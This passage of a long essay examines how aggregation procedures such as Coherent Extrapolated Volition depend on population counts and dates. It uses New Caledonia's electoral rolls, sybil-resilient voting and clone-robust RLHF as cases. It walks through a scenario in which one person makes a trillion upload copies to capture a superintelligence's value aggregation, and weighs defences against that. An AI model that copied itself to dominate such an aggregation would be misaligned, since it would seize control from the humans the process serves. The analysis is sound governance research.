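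After a recent killing, the designer could give the victims' weight to the survivors of their group. Suppose group P has 80 members and group Q has 100, and they want different plans. If members of P kill 40 members of Q, P wins by 80 to 60. Giving each of Q's survivors a weight of 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.67, restores Q's majority and removes P's reason to kill. But the survivors may disagree with what the dead wanted, and if P kills everyone in Q, nobody is left to receive the extra weight. The rule can't reconstruct the population that would otherwise have existed, but it is worth considering as a deterrent if the designer announces it beforehand and somebody keeps good records.

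### Electorates that choose their own members

An electorate can change through its own decisions as well as through births and deaths. In Kevin Roberts's *Dynamic Voting in Clubs* (1999), the current members of a club vote on its next size, knowing that the members of the resulting club will vote on its size after that. A club may stay smaller than most of its members would like because they fear what a larger membership would decide.

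Suppose a town has 100 voters, all of whom would welcome 30 newcomers to help pay for local services. Sixty of them want growth to stop there and would rather have no newcomers than 90. The other 40 want 90. If the first 30 arrive, they will side with the 40, outvote the rest by 70 to 60, and admit another 60. The original majority foresees this and keeps out the first 30, although all 100 voters would prefer a population of 130 to one of 100.

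In *Voting for Voters* (2001), Salvador Barberà, Michael Maschler and Jonathan Shalev studied a related case, a society that admits new members over several periods and lets in any candidate who gets one existing member's vote. Even under this simple rule, members vote strategically. A member may delay admitting a friend who would later admit people the member dislikes, and may even vote for an enemy if this changes whom others admit later. A vote on membership therefore need not show whom the voter wants as a fellow member, let alone who they think deserves a place.

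CEV would have no tactical votes to interpret. But its members would be better informed, so they would foresee the consequences of each admission more clearly and might be more reluctant to let anyone in.

A leader may also benefit from driving people out. In *The Curley Effect* (2005), Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer name this effect after James Michael Curley, who served four terms as mayor of Boston in the first half of the twentieth century. They argue that he favoured his poor Irish supporters with wasteful spending and used inflammatory language that encouraged richer residents of English descent to leave. Boston stagnated, but the departures made the electorate more favourable to him.

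A mayor can gain a majority by making a city poorer if enough opponents leave as a result. Suppose a mayor has 45 supporters and 55 opponents, and a harmful policy causes 12 opponents and one supporter to move away. The mayor then wins by 44 to 43. The result satisfies majority rule among those who remain, but it leaves out the people most harmed by the policy.

Nobody can emigrate from a base of all humanity, so a leader who wanted to influence CEV by changing who is counted would have to reduce opponents' births or shorten their lives. With a national base, a leader could also drive opponents to emigrate, so the procedure would need a rule about citizens who had recently left.

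### New Caledonia's restricted electorate

In New Caledonia, a French territory in the South Pacific with about 265,000 people, both immigration and the choice of date affect who can vote. The indigenous Kanaks made up about 41% of the population in 2019. In 1972, the French prime minister Pierre Messmer explicitly recommended that people from elsewhere settle there to counter demands for independence (Tahiti Infos, *Nouvelle-Calédonie*, 2026). After violent conflict in the 1980s, agreements in 1988 and 1998 restricted who could vote in certain elections, partly so that new arrivals could not determine the territory's future.

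The 1998 agreement, the Nouméa Accord, also provided for a gradual transfer of powers from Paris, a New Caledonian citizenship, and up to three referendums on independence. Devpolicy Blog's *After Bougival* (2026) describes the territory's three current electoral rolls. The general roll covers elections for the French president, the National Assembly, the European Parliament and local councils. A second roll determined who could vote in the referendums, and a third covers elections for the three provincial assemblies and the territory's Congress.

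The accord required ten years' residence for the provincial roll. In 1999 France's Constitutional Council interpreted this as a rolling requirement, so newcomers would qualify after ten years. In 2007 the French parliament amended the constitution to limit the roll, broadly, to people who had settled there by 1998 and their descendants. Someone who arrived in 1999 therefore could not vote even after twenty-five years, although someone who arrived in 1997 could vote after ten. For the referendum roll, people without other qualifying ties needed twenty years' residence by the end of 2014.

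The European Court of Human Rights considered the ten-year requirement in *Py v. France* (2005). The authorities had refused to register Py, a French citizen from the mainland, because he had not lived in New Caledonia long enough. The court thought ten years might seem disproportionate, but it found no violation of his right to vote. It accepted that the territory's turbulent history and its transition towards self-determination created local requirements that justified the restriction. The ruling came before the 2007 amendment, so it gives weaker support to a permanent cut-off than to a ten-year wait.

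Opponents of independence won all three referendums.

| Date | Against independence | For independence | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 56.7% | 43.3% | 81.0% |
| October 2020 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 85.7% |
| December 2021 | 96.5% | 3.5% | 43.9% |

Independence parties asked to postpone the third vote because Kanak communities were mourning people who had died of Covid-19. The French government refused, so the parties told their supporters not to vote. The third result is therefore weak evidence of how opinion had changed since 2020. Many of the residents excluded from the electoral roll opposed independence, so a wider roll would probably have increased the majorities against it in the first two votes.

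### Widening the roll

In 2024 the French government tried to return to a rolling rule by admitting people with ten years' residence to the provincial electoral roll. Riots that began in May killed 14 people and caused more than €2 billion of damage, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Boursorama's *Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). The government later dropped the reform.

By early 2026 the provincial roll still excluded an estimated 37,492 people who were on the general roll, or roughly one in six of the territory's registered voters. Devpolicy Blog reports that about 10,575 of them were born in New Caledonia, of whom 4,145 were Kanaks under customary law and 6,430 were people under ordinary civil law. Some had not met the conditions, while others had chosen not to register. The roll therefore left out thousands of indigenous people as well as recent arrivals.

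The French parliament voted on 20 May 2026 to admit people born in the territory to the provincial electoral roll, and 10,519 joined, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Provinciales* (2026). The roll for the 28 June elections had about 192,500 names, up from 169,000 in 2019. The new law accounted for fewer than half of the added names, and many of the others were presumably young people who had come of age.

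Tahiti Infos' *Les loyalistes gagnent du terrain, mais sans majorité au Congrès* gives the provisional results. The main alliance against independence won 24 of the 54 seats in Congress, up from 19, while three pro-independence groups won 26 between them. Éveil océanien, a party founded in 2019 to represent people from the Pacific islands of Wallis and Futuna, won the other four. It supports neither side on independence, so its seats show that migrants and their descendants don't all vote for the power that brought them there.

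These results don't show how much the wider roll mattered. The main alliance gained seats partly because moderate parties opposed to independence won none. People had also been leaving the territory, whose population fell by about 7,000 between 2019 and 2025. According to Conflits' *Nouvelle-Calédonie*, an opinion article critical of the restrictions, many residents had expected that Europeans leaving since the riots would help the independence side. That side still had no majority.

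Negotiations over the territory's future have stalled. A constitutional reform based on talks at Bougival, near Paris, would have created a State of New Caledonia within France, but the National Assembly rejected it in April 2026 by 190 votes to 107. In November the overseas minister, Naïma Moutchou, said she would respect local leaders' choice not to resume talks before the French president's term ends in 2027, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026). She also told a pro-independence deputy that she had no mandate to organise a break with France, as DNC's *La ministre répond à Emmanuel Tjibaou* reports, but she proposed changes to the law governing the territory's institutions.

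New Caledonia's Southern Province, whose leaders oppose independence, has put up 300 posters in the Paris metro inviting people to move to the territory. The territory's government also plans to exempt new residents aged 62 or over from income tax on their pensions and outside investment income for 15 years, provided they have about €250,000 in the bank. The government's spokesman expects 500 to 1,000 people to come in the first two or three years. Tahiti Infos reports that the province's president, Sonia Backès, denies any plan to settle the territory for political ends and says the territory needs people to survive. Pro-independence members of the government think the tax plan is mainly politically motivated, according to DNC's *Et tout s'emballe*.

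Both motives are plausible, and someone would have to decide between them to apply the intent test. The restricted roll makes that decision less urgent, because retirees who arrive now cannot vote in provincial elections, whatever the motive for inviting them. Even if all 1,000 could vote, they would make up only about 0.5% of the roll. But if retirees kept arriving, the number of excluded residents would grow, and so would the pressure to let them vote.

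### Competing claims to fairness

Supporters of independence argue that a colonised people should decide its own future, and that France should not be able to outvote it by bringing in more settlers. The United Nations still lists New Caledonia as a non-self-governing territory. Messmer's circular shows that the fear of deliberate settlement has a basis in French policy. The main independence coalition, the FLNKS, wanted the 2026 elections to use the existing roll, without adding even people born in the territory.

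Opponents of independence argue that long-term residents should be able to choose the local institutions that govern them, and they have called for "the broadest possible opening of the electorate". Before the 2026 change, they opposed a compromise limited to people born in the territory. About 27,000 people who can vote for the president of France remain excluded from the provincial roll. Some of them moved to the territory as adults more than twenty-five years ago.

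The dispute resembles the regress over past base dates, but 1998 is easier to defend than an arbitrary year because the two sides negotiated it to end a conflict. People who moved there later could have known about the restrictions, although the rule did not become permanent until 2007. Children born there afterwards did not choose to move there, so the case for changing the rule was strongest for them. The number of people living under institutions they cannot help to choose also grows with each decade.

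Opening the roll to every French resident would solve that problem, but it would let future migration change the electorate almost immediately. In a study by Anthony Tutugoro of the University of New Caledonia, cited by Devpolicy Blog, 63% of respondents rejected the idea and 25% approved of it.

A long rolling residence requirement would make settlement a slower and less reliable way to gain votes, and those who stay would know when they will start to count. The number of people admitted would depend heavily on the length of the requirement. Of the residents excluded before the 2026 change, 5,562 had lived there for more than 15 years, while 13,790 met a ten-year requirement. But supporters of independence have reason to distrust even the longer requirement, because it would only delay settlement's effect on the electorate.

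## When people can be copied or counted twice

Births and migration change a population slowly, because new members have to grow up or move. If someone could run a human mind on a computer, they could copy it like any other file. One person's copies could then outnumber everyone else within days, and that person would control the outcome under a rule that weighted every mind equally.

### A trillion copies of one villain

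In Wei Dai's short story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, set in 2045, Dr. Evil is losing a race to build the first superintelligence. His rival, the Singularity Institute, which published Yudkowsky's CEV proposal, will start CEV in a week. Dr. Evil can upload people by scanning their brains and running them as software, but the uploads think too slowly to help him catch up. He reasons that CEV gives every human equal weight and that uploads surely count as human, so he decides to upload himself and make a trillion copies.

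He has room to store only a few hundred uploads, but a trillion identical files compress to little more than the size of one. He worries that the AI might treat identical copies as a single person, so he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still have almost everything in common, so the archive still compresses enough to fit.

If there are eight billion other people, their share of the total weight falls to:

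8 billion ÷ (8 billion + 1 trillion) = 0.8%

Dr. Evil needs just over eight billion copies for a majority, and his trillion is about 125 times that. Yudkowsky's caution about saying "yes" would hardly help. Even if opposition counted double, everyone else's objections would count as 16 billion against a trillion.

Readers of the story suggested reasons why the plan might fail. Vladimir_Nesov thought that extrapolation might remove Dr. Evil's bad intentions, but Baughn replied that a careful designer should assume he would still be evil after reflection. dclayh argued that copies who each wanted to rule the world would oppose one another. That is true if each wants to rule in person, but the copies would all agree if Dr. Evil just wants the world arranged to his taste, whoever is in charge.

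Scott Alexander at first accepted part of the result, arguing that if most conscious beings are copies of Dr. Evil, it really does become important to give them what they want. He called this "a bug in the universe", not in CEV. He suggested that the AI could still deter such schemes by committing to destroy the copies. Wei Dai asked whose preferences would favour that commitment, since the copies would hold 99% of the weight. Alexander conceded that the AI would stop anyone who tried the trick later but would not undo what Dr. Evil had already done. A designer therefore has to deal with copies before reading anyone's preferences.

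Wei Dai meant the story as evidence against preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. One commenter objected that CEV is a different theory. Wei Dai answered that both involve giving people what they want and weighting individuals equally, and that Dr. Evil exploits this combination.

### A scientist at the wrong moment

Another commenter imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV. To solve a hard problem, he splits himself into trillions of branches, each of which tests one hypothesis. When a branch finds the answer, he merges or discards the others. The reading date happens to fall while he is still working.

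If the scientist has a trillion branches on that day, everyone else again has less than 1% of the weight. A week later he might be one person among eight billion. He has not tried to influence anything, so a rule against changing numbers on purpose would not apply to him. Dr. Evil's scheme might look like fraud that a good investigator could detect, but the scientist has committed no fraud, so the designer has to decide how many people to count him as.

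### Giving copies less weight

The discussion produced several ways to reduce the weight of copies. The table gives the combined weight of Dr. Evil and a trillion copies who each have one new hour of experience, and of the scientist if he has a trillion branches that have each worked for a week. An ordinary person has a weight of 1.

| Rule | Dr. Evil | The scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every mind | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
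| Weight by hours of distinct experience | 3.3 million | 560 million |
| Identical goals count once | 1 | 1 |
| Each further copy counts a tenth as much as the last | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Copies divide one person's weight | 1 | 1 |

A commenter called Blueberry proposed the first three of these repairs. Under the first, a person with 300,000 hours of experience (about 34 years) has a weight of 1, and a copy with one hour of its own has a weight of 1/300,000. Blueberry then rejected the rule, thinking that ten trillion copies with one new hour each would overwhelm the Earth's population. The arithmetic is wrong:

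10 trillion ÷ 300,000 = 33 million

That is about 0.4% of eight billion. To match everyone else, Dr. Evil would need 2.4 quadrillion hours of new experience, or ten days for each of ten trillion copies. The rule is better than its inventor thought, because producing experience takes computing power as well as storage. But the protection would weaken as computers improved, since an upload that thought a thousand times as fast as a human would live through ten days in about 14 minutes.

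The rule also treats the scientist as 560 million people, which is enough to decide a close question. If the designer applied it to everyone, a newborn would have almost no weight and a 68-year-old would count twice as much as a 34-year-old. Applying it only to copies avoids this, but then the designer has to define a copy. Another commenter, JoshuaZ, asked whether identical twins who grew up together should count for slightly less than two unrelated people.

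Counting identical goals only once defeats the simplest version of the attack, but it also gives less weight to ordinary people who happen to share the same goals. If sixty people with identical goals favour plan X, and forty people whose goals all differ slightly favour plan Y, then Y wins by 40 to 1.

Counting people with identical goals as one person fits CEV especially badly, because extrapolation is supposed to bring people closer together and CEV treats their agreement as a reason to act. If eight billion people came to share exactly the same goals, this rule would give a single dissenter as much weight as all of them. Dr. Evil could also get round the rule by giving each of his copies a different favourite number and changing nothing else. Blueberry expected that copies with different goals would no longer all want something evil, but these copies still would.

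With a tenfold discount, the original has a weight of 1, the first copy 0.1, the second 0.01, and so on. However many copies there are, the total cannot exceed 10/9:

1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + … = 10/9 ≈ 1.11

Blueberry applied the discount to everyone who shared a goal, so a billion people who wanted the same thing would also have a combined weight of 1.11. Two people who opposed them for different reasons would have a combined weight of 2 and win. If the discount applied only to copies, it would not affect people who merely agreed. But the ninth copy would have a billionth of a person's weight, even after living apart from the original for fifty years and becoming someone quite different.

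Dividing one person's weight equally among all the copies is fairer to later copies and removes the gain from making them. But it also lets people attack others by copying them. Someone who stole a recording of a woman's mind could make 999 copies and alter them to oppose her, which would leave her with a thousandth of her former weight. Under the tenfold discount, she would keep her full weight, provided the designer could tell which of the thousand was the original.

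### Measuring how different people are

Some commenters wanted to weight minds by how much they differ from the others. Dr. Evil's copies would then count for little more than one person, because they are so similar. The commenter Tiiba compared this to an election with one vote per party, in which a handful of cranks would have nearly as much influence as the Democrats. PhilGoetz objected that an information-based measure of difference would give great weight to insane people and very little to uniform cultures. The followers of each major religion might together count as one person where their basic beliefs are concerned.

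Others proposed extrapolating all possible humans, so that no change in the actual population could matter. Wei Dai replied that the AI would then need a definition that picks out human minds from all possible minds. One approach is to describe a typical human and include every mind sufficiently similar. But whoever chose the typical human would largely determine the result, and using the average of everyone alive would again let Dr. Evil sway it by copying himself. If a trait is 0 in ordinary people and 1 in Dr. Evil, the average after the copying is 0.992.

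Alexandros suggested that the AI could use existing people to learn the outer boundary of humanity rather than its average. Adding a trillion near-identical minds would barely move the boundary, though killing everyone of a particular kind might shift it. Even if this worked, living people would have no more say than people who will never exist.

### Leaving copies out

Blueberry's more cautious plan started with biological, non-duplicated, naturally born adults without mental illness and let their idealised preferences decide whom to add. "Naturally born" excluded anyone conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which today would mean well over ten million living people. NancyLebovitz asked what danger such people posed and thought that writing the distinction into something so important would lead to prejudice. Blueberry agreed that they were probably harmless but argued that the first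 group could add them later, whereas a first group that wrongly included ten trillion copies could never remove them.

This is a good argument against admitting a trillion unknown minds by default. It doesn't justify excluding people conceived by IVF, who make up a fraction of 1% of humanity and whom nobody created to win a vote. The people already in the base would risk little by admitting them, because doing so would rarely change the result. The same people would have much more reason to refuse a trillion uploads, even if the uploads had a just claim to be included.

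A narrower exclusion would count only minds that are running. One commenter argued that the stored copies in Dr. Evil's archive are closer to potential people than actual ones until they receive more computing power. Ordinary people have even more potential copies than he has stored. Counting only running minds would defeat the plan in the story, at least until Dr. Evil had enough computers to run his copies. But it would also exclude cryonics patients, whom the Arbital account includes if anyone can retrieve them. And it would count every one of the scientist's branches, since they are all running.

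### Copied voters and copied options

Independence of clones, a property of voting rules that the economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, concerns copies of the options, not of the voters. A voting rule has this property if adding a near-duplicate of an option does not change which option wins, except that a duplicate of the winner may win instead.

Suppose sixty people prefer X to Y and forty prefer Y to X. If somebody replaces X with two almost identical plans, X's supporters might split 30–30, and Y would win under plurality with 40. Duplicates can also help an option. The Borda count gives each option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it, so with only two options X beats Y by 60 to 40. Now add Y′, which everyone thinks is slightly worse than Y. X's supporters rank the plans X, Y, Y′ and Y's supporters rank them Y, Y′, X, so Y wins with 140 points to X's 120.

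An instant run-off passes this test. When X's supporters split between two versions of X, the run-off eliminates one version and moves its votes to the other. But it doesn't protect against copied voters. If one of Y's forty supporters makes 21 copies of himself, a correctly applied run-off elects Y by 61 to 60.

The same distinction applies to research on training AI systems. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm learns from their choices how to score answers. The standard algorithm ranks answers by their average win rate, or how often each one beats the others. It therefore resembles the Borda count and is similarly sensitive to duplicates.

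Suppose people compare descriptions of a city. The romance description beats art in 60% of comparisons and food in 65%, so it wins 62.5% on average. Art beats food in 80% and romance in 40%, an average of 60%. If somebody adds a near-duplicate of the food description, art's average rises to 67% and romance's only to 63%. Art moves into first place because its 80% win rate against food now counts twice.

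Procaccia and colleagues proved that adding a near-duplicate answer can substantially change the standard algorithm's scores. Their alternative gives less weight to answers that resemble others. It represents possible answers as points in a space and weights each answer by the share of that space that is closer to it than to any other answer. In their illustration, three answers at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth next to one of the 0.375 corners gives that pair a combined weight of 0.42, so the other two answers lose little weight.

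They also tested both methods on descriptions of Paris. An AI model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates shifted the standard algorithm's favourite topic from romance to art, while the weighted version's scores barely changed. The researchers point out that one constructed example does not show how often duplicates cause trouble in practice. Their proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair of answers, which real training data may not contain.

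The method handles only copied answers. If a company hired a thousand people who all preferred food, or created a thousand fake accounts that did, the weights would not change, because they depend on the answers and not on who judged them. People could be weighted in the same way, but the justification for weighting answers is that the designer learns little new about what people want from a second copy. That reason does not apply to people, because someone who agrees with another person still has her own life, which the result will also affect.

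### Voting with false names

On the internet, one person can often vote several times under different names. Computer scientists call a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by doing this. Vincent Conitzer and others have shown that this requirement rules out almost every useful voting rule.

Suppose there are two options, X and Y, and the rule is false-name-proof and never makes anyone worse off for having voted. Once X has one supporter, a second vote for X cannot raise its chance of winning, or the first supporter would cast it under a false name. It cannot lower X's chance either, or a genuine second supporter would do better not to vote. So extra votes for either option make no difference, and a count of 60 to 40 must produce the same chances as a count of 1 to 1. If the rule treats the options equally, both counts lead to a coin toss, so the rule can respond to people's wishes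 only when everybody agrees.

Complete protection therefore requires removing all of a majority's ordinary power. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, note that the earlier proofs treated additional votes as free, and they examine what happens when each one has a cost. A cost would discourage anyone who would have to spend more than they could gain. It would be a weak defence against Dr. Evil, who pays almost nothing for each copy and hopes to gain control of the world.

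### Living with some false votes

A less demanding approach accepts that some voters will be fake or duplicate identities, which computer scientists call sybils, and limits the damage they can do. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, ask for two guarantees. Sybil safety means that sybils cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters. Sybil liveness means that genuine voters can still change it when the sybils object.

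For a choice between one proposal and the status quo, they require a simple majority plus half the sybils' share of all voters. If that share is σ, the worst case for safety is that every sybil supports the proposal along with exactly half of the genuine voters. Their combined share of the vote is:

σ + (1 − σ) ÷ 2 = ½ + σ ÷ 2

If the proposal gets more than this, most genuine voters must support it. With ten sybils among 100 voters, for example, it needs at least 56 votes. Even if all ten sybils vote for it, at least 46 of the 90 genuine voters must have done so too.

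The cost appears when the sybils oppose a change that genuine voters want.

| Sybils' share of all voters | Votes a proposal must exceed | Genuine voters' support it must exceed if all sybils oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| One third | 67% | Impossible |

Once sybils make up a third of the voters, they can block every change, even if all the genuine voters want it. With eight billion genuine people, the rule therefore works only if there are fewer than four billion copies, and Dr. Evil has 250 times that many.

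The protection can also block genuine majorities when there are no sybils. A community that allows for 20% sybils must reject a proposal that 58% of its members support, because the threshold is 60%. This favours the status quo, as Yudkowsky's bias towards "no" does.

The guarantees depend on every genuine voter taking part. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, show how abstention helps the sybils. Suppose two sybils support a change and three genuine voters oppose it, but two of the genuine voters don't vote. The change passes by 2 to 1. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues propose adding imaginary votes for the status quo. Two of these would defeat the change by 3 to 2, but they would also make it harder for genuine voters to change anything. Abstention isn't a problem for CEV, because it counts people whether or not they take part.

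The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on the number of sybils. Shahaf and colleagues suggest inspecting a random sample of voters, for instance by checking their Facebook profiles. That might work for telling real people from fake profiles. An upload's copies would be harder to classify, because each might have memories, wishes and something to lose. Someone who casts a second ballot under a false name misrepresents how many people want something, but a billion copies who want it may be a billion people. The designer would then have to decide whether copies are entitled to a say, which sampling cannot determine.

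### Digital minds as citizens

Copies may have a strong claim to count. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience. If that is right, Dr. Evil did not need to make his copies different. They also propose two principles of non-discrimination, under which neither what beings are made of nor how they came into existence should affect their moral status if they function in the same way and have the same conscious experience.

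In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe that ordinary democratic principles would entitle digital minds to political control, including control over property and welfare payments, if they formed a large enough majority. That could happen quickly. If one digital mind copied itself every month and each copy did the same, the copies would outnumber today's humans in 33 months.

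Shulman and Bostrom warn that arguments for giving humans a special privilege resemble those people have used to justify racial oppression and the abuse of animals. They prefer to ask which restrictions we would accept if humans had the same abilities as digital minds. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit how many they made. Parents might have to put up enough money to support each child, or apply for a permit. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". The creator might have to share one vote with all the copies. If we would accept such rules for ourselves, it may be fair to apply similar ones to digital minds.

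The test is persuasive because it does not depend on what anyone is made of. But new minds can share their creator's vote only if the creator has one. A company has no vote to divide, so if it built a million new minds, they would either need their own votes or have none.

In the later paper, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. They would allow limits on the political power of illegally made copies, partly to remove the incentive to make them. They consider this compatible with equal moral status, since two beings can matter equally and still have different legal powers. But such limits would penalise the copies for their creator's crime. Regulating creation in advance avoids that injustice, although it requires close supervision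 of any computer capable of running a mind.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider how humans could stay safe once they were outnumbered. One possibility is to create a large majority of contented digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement. This resembles Dr. Evil's method, though its purpose is kinder. Under CEV, creating these minds would mean adding members to the base because of how they would vote. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is wrong to engineer new minds to guarantee their consent, and they note that many people would object to parents who used genetic engineering to select their children's political loyalties.

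*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the two philosophers conflate the case where a single digital mind benefits far more from resources than any human could with the case where digital minds matter more in total because there are so many of them. The difference matters when choosing an aggregation rule. Majority rule would give a single mind with a million times a human's strength of feeling only one vote, whereas that mind could dominate a sum of utilities. But majority rule offers no protection against a million ordinary digital minds, because they would have a million votes.

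*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* finds the propositions too conservative and too focused on human ways of living. It compares them to an attempt to update the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for a world in which the declaration's basic categories no longer apply. A commenter on Wei Dai's story similarly argued that if minds regularly split and merge, any ethical theory that relies on counting individuals "appears doomed". red75 replied that people would still have to decide whether it was acceptable to merge with a copy against its will or to use one as a slave. Even if votes lost their meaning in such a world, other moral questions could remain.

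Some digital minds might not be copies of humans. In Bowman's collection, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg set standards of agency and patiency for AI voters that would exclude many sybils. A spam program that registers a million accounts would fail because it cannot be wronged. But the standards would not limit the number of minds that qualify, since any exact copy of an AI that meets them would meet them too. A country that gave the vote to its first AI citizen would therefore need a rule about copying before the next election.

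## Whether a result that depends on numbers or dates is legitimate

A baby boom, a new border or the creation of many copies of existing people can reverse a collective result even if nobody's preferences change. The people who lose may reasonably ask why they should accept the new result. A procedure is legitimate if it has the standing to settle the matter for them even though they disagree with the result.

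Legitimacy is a lower standard than justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) reports John Rawls's view that an institution can be legitimate but unjust. For example, a government may set an unfair tax rate and still have the right to collect the tax. Legitimacy also differs from authority. David Enoch writes in *On Estlund's democratic authority* that the philosopher David Estlund calls a state legitimate if the process behind its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them. The state has authority if its commands can create moral duties.

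Yudkowsky writes of his own proposal that "A CEV has no moral authority" unless someone is foolish enough to treat it as a god. If it did something he disliked, he would feel no obligation to change his opinion. He might have overlooked a reason, but his own idealised preferences might also differ from humanity's, or the extrapolation might be wrong. The AI would still act, though, and people who disagreed could not stop it, so it would need legitimacy even without moral authority.

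A good argument for building the machine would not be enough to make its use legitimate. John Simmons, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that no particular state gains a right to rule just because having states is shown to be better than having none. Similarly, CEV might be the best available way to direct a superintelligence without giving eight billion people a reason to accept one project's decision to switch it on.

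### An equal say

Some philosophers, such as Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano, base legitimacy on fairness. They point out that people disagree deeply about which outcomes are good, so people lack a shared standard for judging results and need a fair way to settle the disagreement. Christiano adds that only democracy publicly treats people as equals.

On this view, a result should depend on numbers. If sixty people favour plan X, forty favour plan Y, and thirty more supporters of Y then join the group, a rule that kept X in place would give the newcomers less influence than everyone else. Estlund objects that a coin toss is also fair, and it ignores numbers. But people's opinions don't affect how a coin lands. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats the options alike, always gives an answer, and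 lets one person's change of mind break a tie. Anyone who wants each person's opinion to be able to affect the result must accept that adding a person can change it.

Dependence on dates is harder to defend on grounds of equality than dependence on numbers. After an election, the losers and the people who were too young to vote can reopen the question at the next one. A single permanent reading of preferences treats everyone alive on the reading date equally but gives people born later no say. They can object that they will never have a vote, though they have little reason to complain that an earlier vote went differently from how theirs would have gone.

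CEV also gives people equal weight, but not necessarily an equal say. In *Power and Equality*, Daniel Viehoff describes political power as the opportunity to influence political decisions. If a king had a perfect pollster and always did what most of his subjects wanted, his policies would match those of a democracy, but his subjects would have no power over him. In *Rule Over None II*, Niko Kolodny (2014) denies that the case for democracy is that it gives people what they want. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) instead bases that case on a concern that nobody should stand above or below anyone else, so the king's subjects could still object to being his subjects.

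A defender of CEV could reply that an AI is not a person, so living under one is more like living in a climate than under a king. That is a fair reply about the AI, but it does not apply to the people who chose whose preferences to count, when to read them and how to aggregate them, because they had a power over everyone else that nobody had over them.

Yudkowsky thought the AI might need only a rough statistical model of the population, rather than a model of each person, if all it had to do was find a few emergency measures that nearly everyone would want. He would like to know that his own choices had played a part, because that would give him a sense of participation, but he guessed that CEV could work without it. Participation matters much more to anyone who bases legitimacy on an equal say.

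### Whether larger numbers bring better judgment

Other philosophers think legitimacy depends at least partly on how good a procedure's decisions are. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund argues that a democratic procedure's decisions can be legitimate, even when mistaken, if the procedure does better than chance by standards acceptable from every reasonable point of view. He compares this to a properly conducted trial, which can justify punishing someone who turns out to be innocent. He rejects the simpler view that a democratic decision is legitimate only if it is likely to be correct.

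If legitimacy depends on reliability, deciding by numbers is acceptable only if larger numbers improve the decision. The best-known argument that they do is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose one of two options is correct and people judge independently. If each person is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is even more likely to be right, and its reliability rises with the number of people.

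| Number of people | Chance the majority is right if each person is right 55% of the time | Chance if each person is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If most people share a prejudice, however, asking more people makes the wrong answer almost certain, as the last column shows.

The theorem bears on replication invariance because multiplying every vote by ten changes how strongly the result supports the majority's view. If each person is right 55% of the time and the two options initially seem equally likely to be correct, a vote of 6 to 4 makes the odds in favour of the majority's view about 1.5 to 1. A vote of 60 to 40 makes them about 55 to 1. The formula is (0.55 ÷ 0.45)ᵐ, where m is the majority's lead in votes, so the odds depend on the lead and not the percentage. Someone who wants a reliable decision should therefore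 be much more confident in the second result, although wanting an equal say gives no reason to treat the two votes differently.

Independence is the difficult condition. Thirty children who have absorbed their parents' opinion add almost no evidence, and a trillion copies of one villain provide no more than the villain alone. The reliability account therefore easily explains why copies should not decide a question, which the equal-say account does not. But it also threatens CEV as a whole, because a single AI would extrapolate everyone's volition. If its method had a 10% chance of an error that affected everyone in the same way, the result would have a 10% chance of being wrong, whether the AI modelled a hundred people or eight billion.

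It is also unclear what the idealised people would be right about. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that citizens who lost a properly conducted vote would realise they had been mistaken about the common good. Since the result was what they had been looking for all along, it was easier to see why it should bind them. But if forty people in a hundred still favour Y after correcting every mistake, losing by 60 to 40 shows them only that there are fewer of them. The number of people who hold a view can be evidence about a question with an answer, such as whether a plan would flood a city, but it is much less useful once people disagree only about what they want.

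On this account, the date on which preferences are read matters only if people judge better at one time than at another, and a designer can seldom know in advance whether they do.

Cristina Lafont objects to basing democracy on reliability at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that a citizen is someone to whom others owe a justification, not just a source of information for finding the correct answer. CEV uses people mainly as sources of information. Yudkowsky wanted it to "shut up and help". He thought that even displaying its reasoning would harm people, because they should work out their own philosophies and might start asking the machine instead. The worry about dependence is sensible, but people would have to live with decisions that nobody had explained to them.

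### An agreement that nobody made

John Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power without their own consent. Few people have ever given such consent, and David Hume pointed out that most states began in violence. Immanuel Kant and later Rawls therefore asked what people could or would agree to under suitable conditions. This kind of argument seems to suit CEV, which is meant to calculate what people would want if they were better informed.

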